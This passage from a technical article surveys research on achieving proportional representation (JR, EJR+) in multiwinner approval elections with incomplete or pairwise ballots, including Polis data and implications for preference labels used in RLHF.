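The axioms may be easy to satisfy in real elections. *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections* (2025) finds that JR and EJR+ often rule out few committees in participatory-budgeting data, though in some elections they rule out many. This can't be the whole explanation. Kehne took two of the five elections from that paper because a random committee would be very unlikely to satisfy the axioms in them.

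Kehne proves that an election can need more than about k³ ballots only if some committee divides most of the electorate into k nearly equal groups, each approving just one of its members. Real opinion is rarely divided so neatly. If a fixed share of voters, such as 30%, approves the same option, about k² ballots are enough however large k becomes.

### Voters who see only a few options

Full approval ballots are unrealistic when there are hundreds of options. For example, participants in a discussion about ride-sharing in Taiwan on the Polis platform submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on fewer than 11 of them (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022, *Representation with Incomplete Votes*).

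*Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (Imber, Israel and colleagues, 2021) studies whether a committee satisfies JR however the missing votes turn out. For such data, the answer would almost always be no. If the platform had shown comments evenly, then whichever five comments were chosen, about three-quarters of participants would have seen none of them, and those participants might all approve the same unchosen comment.

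Halpern, Kehne and colleagues therefore ask which comments to show to whom. They first consider *non-adaptive* schedules, which fix every question in advance, and make the task easier by assuming that each question reveals the exact votes of the whole population on up to t options. Suppose k = 2, half of the voters approve only option x, and the other half approve only y and z. JR requires x, but all three options have 50% approval. Unless the schedule puts two of them in the same question, the collector can't tell them apart and omits x a third of the time. The three could be any of the m options, so the schedule has to cover on the order of m² pairs. With larger committees, the difference may show only in questions that include more of the options together. A computer search for such cases led to a lower bound of order m¹¹ on the number of questions for some committee sizes.

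*Adaptive* questioning reduces the dependence on m from m¹¹ to roughly m. The collector keeps a provisional committee and shows every voter all of it, plus a few other options. With five committee places and 20 comments per voter, 13 batches cover the other 192 comments in the Taiwanese discussion. The collector uses the answers to calculate how much each option would add to the committee's PAV score, averaged over voters, then swaps in the best one and repeats until no addition would raise the score by 1/k. This guarantees EJR+, because if ℓ/k of the voters approved an unchosen option and each approved fewer than ℓ committee members, adding that option would raise the score by at least (ℓ/k) · (1/ℓ) = 1/k.

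When each question goes to a single random voter, the method needs on the order of m · k⁶ · log k · log m voters. The constants are large, and for the Taiwanese discussion, with five places and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 4.3 billion people.

In practice, a few hundred people can be enough. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues ran simulations on 13 Polis datasets with 87 to 1,000 voters, each voting on 20 comments. A refined method, which reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often, reached the stopping condition in 83% of cases and came fairly close in the rest. Approval voting missed it in 38%, despite having everyone's vote on every comment. But a statistical model predicted most of the votes in these simulations to fill in missing answers, so real disagreement may be less regular.

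Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, find a similar gap for coverage. Getting close to 63% of the maximum coverage takes at least order m² questions if they are fixed in advance, but only about m if they can depend on earlier answers. No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher share, even with full ballots, unless P = NP. The Borda rule, however, needs only about m log m labels on random pairs drawn in advance to find a clear winner, because it doesn't need to know which preferences belong to the same voter.

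### Can questions about pairs be enough?

The adaptive method shows each voter more than k options, which becomes impractical for long lists. Huang, Kehne and Yang (2026), in *Proportionality from Low-Dimensional Approval Data*, ask when a few options per voter are enough however large k is, and cite RLHF as one reason to care. Their smallest question shows a voter two options and asks whether they approve each one. They have positive results for three kinds of electorate:

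- **Options on a line.** Each voter approves an unbroken stretch, as when statements run from left to right politically. If the collector knows the order, about m questions on pairs are enough for EJR+. If not, a fixed schedule needs on the order of m², which is also enough.
- **Short approval lists.** If nobody approves more than q options, pairs guarantee JR for groups q/2 times the usual size. With q = 4, that means groups of at least 2/k.
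- **A few types of voter.** If there are only s different ballots in the population, about m log s questions on s options each reveal the whole profile. Huang and colleagues conjecture that pairs are enough for JR when s is at most k, but have no proof.

The first case works because a voter who approves an unchosen option c and any member of the committee must also approve the nearest member on that side. Call the nearest members on the two sides l and r, and write P(x, y) for the share of voters who approve both x and y. The share who approve c but nothing in the committee is then

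P(c) − P(l, c) − P(c, r) + P(l, r),

which contains no group of three. In general, nobody knows how many options each voter must see.

Questions can also refer to positions instead of particular options. *Multiwinner Voting with Spatial Preferences under Incomplete Information* (Springham, Elkind and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every option has a known position on each of d issues and that voters approve the options that fall within their range on every issue. A typical question is whether a voter would reject every project more economically focused than a given one. In a sufficiently large electorate, about d · log(dk) such questions per voter are enough for EJR+, regardless of the number of options. Somebody must first place every option correctly on every issue, which would be difficult for free-text responses.

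An ordinary preference label contains less information than any of these questions. A rater who prefers a to b might approve both or neither. Voting theorists have a comparable axiom for rankings, *proportionality for solid coalitions*, which requires among other things that if at least 1/k of voters rank an option first, the committee include it. Suppose the task is to choose two options out of three:

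| Population | Required committee |
|---|---|
| half a > b > c, half c > b > a | a and c |
| half b > a > c, half c > a > b | b and c |
| half a > c > b, half b > c > a | a and b |

As in the earlier plurality examples, every win rate is 50%, so any procedure that uses only pairwise labels fails at least two-thirds of the time in one of these populations. Complete rankings would remove this obstacle, but Kehne shows that the k³ lower bound and the impossibility for the Droop version also apply to rankings. A developer who wants a representative list should therefore ask raters which options they find acceptable, as well as which of two they prefer.
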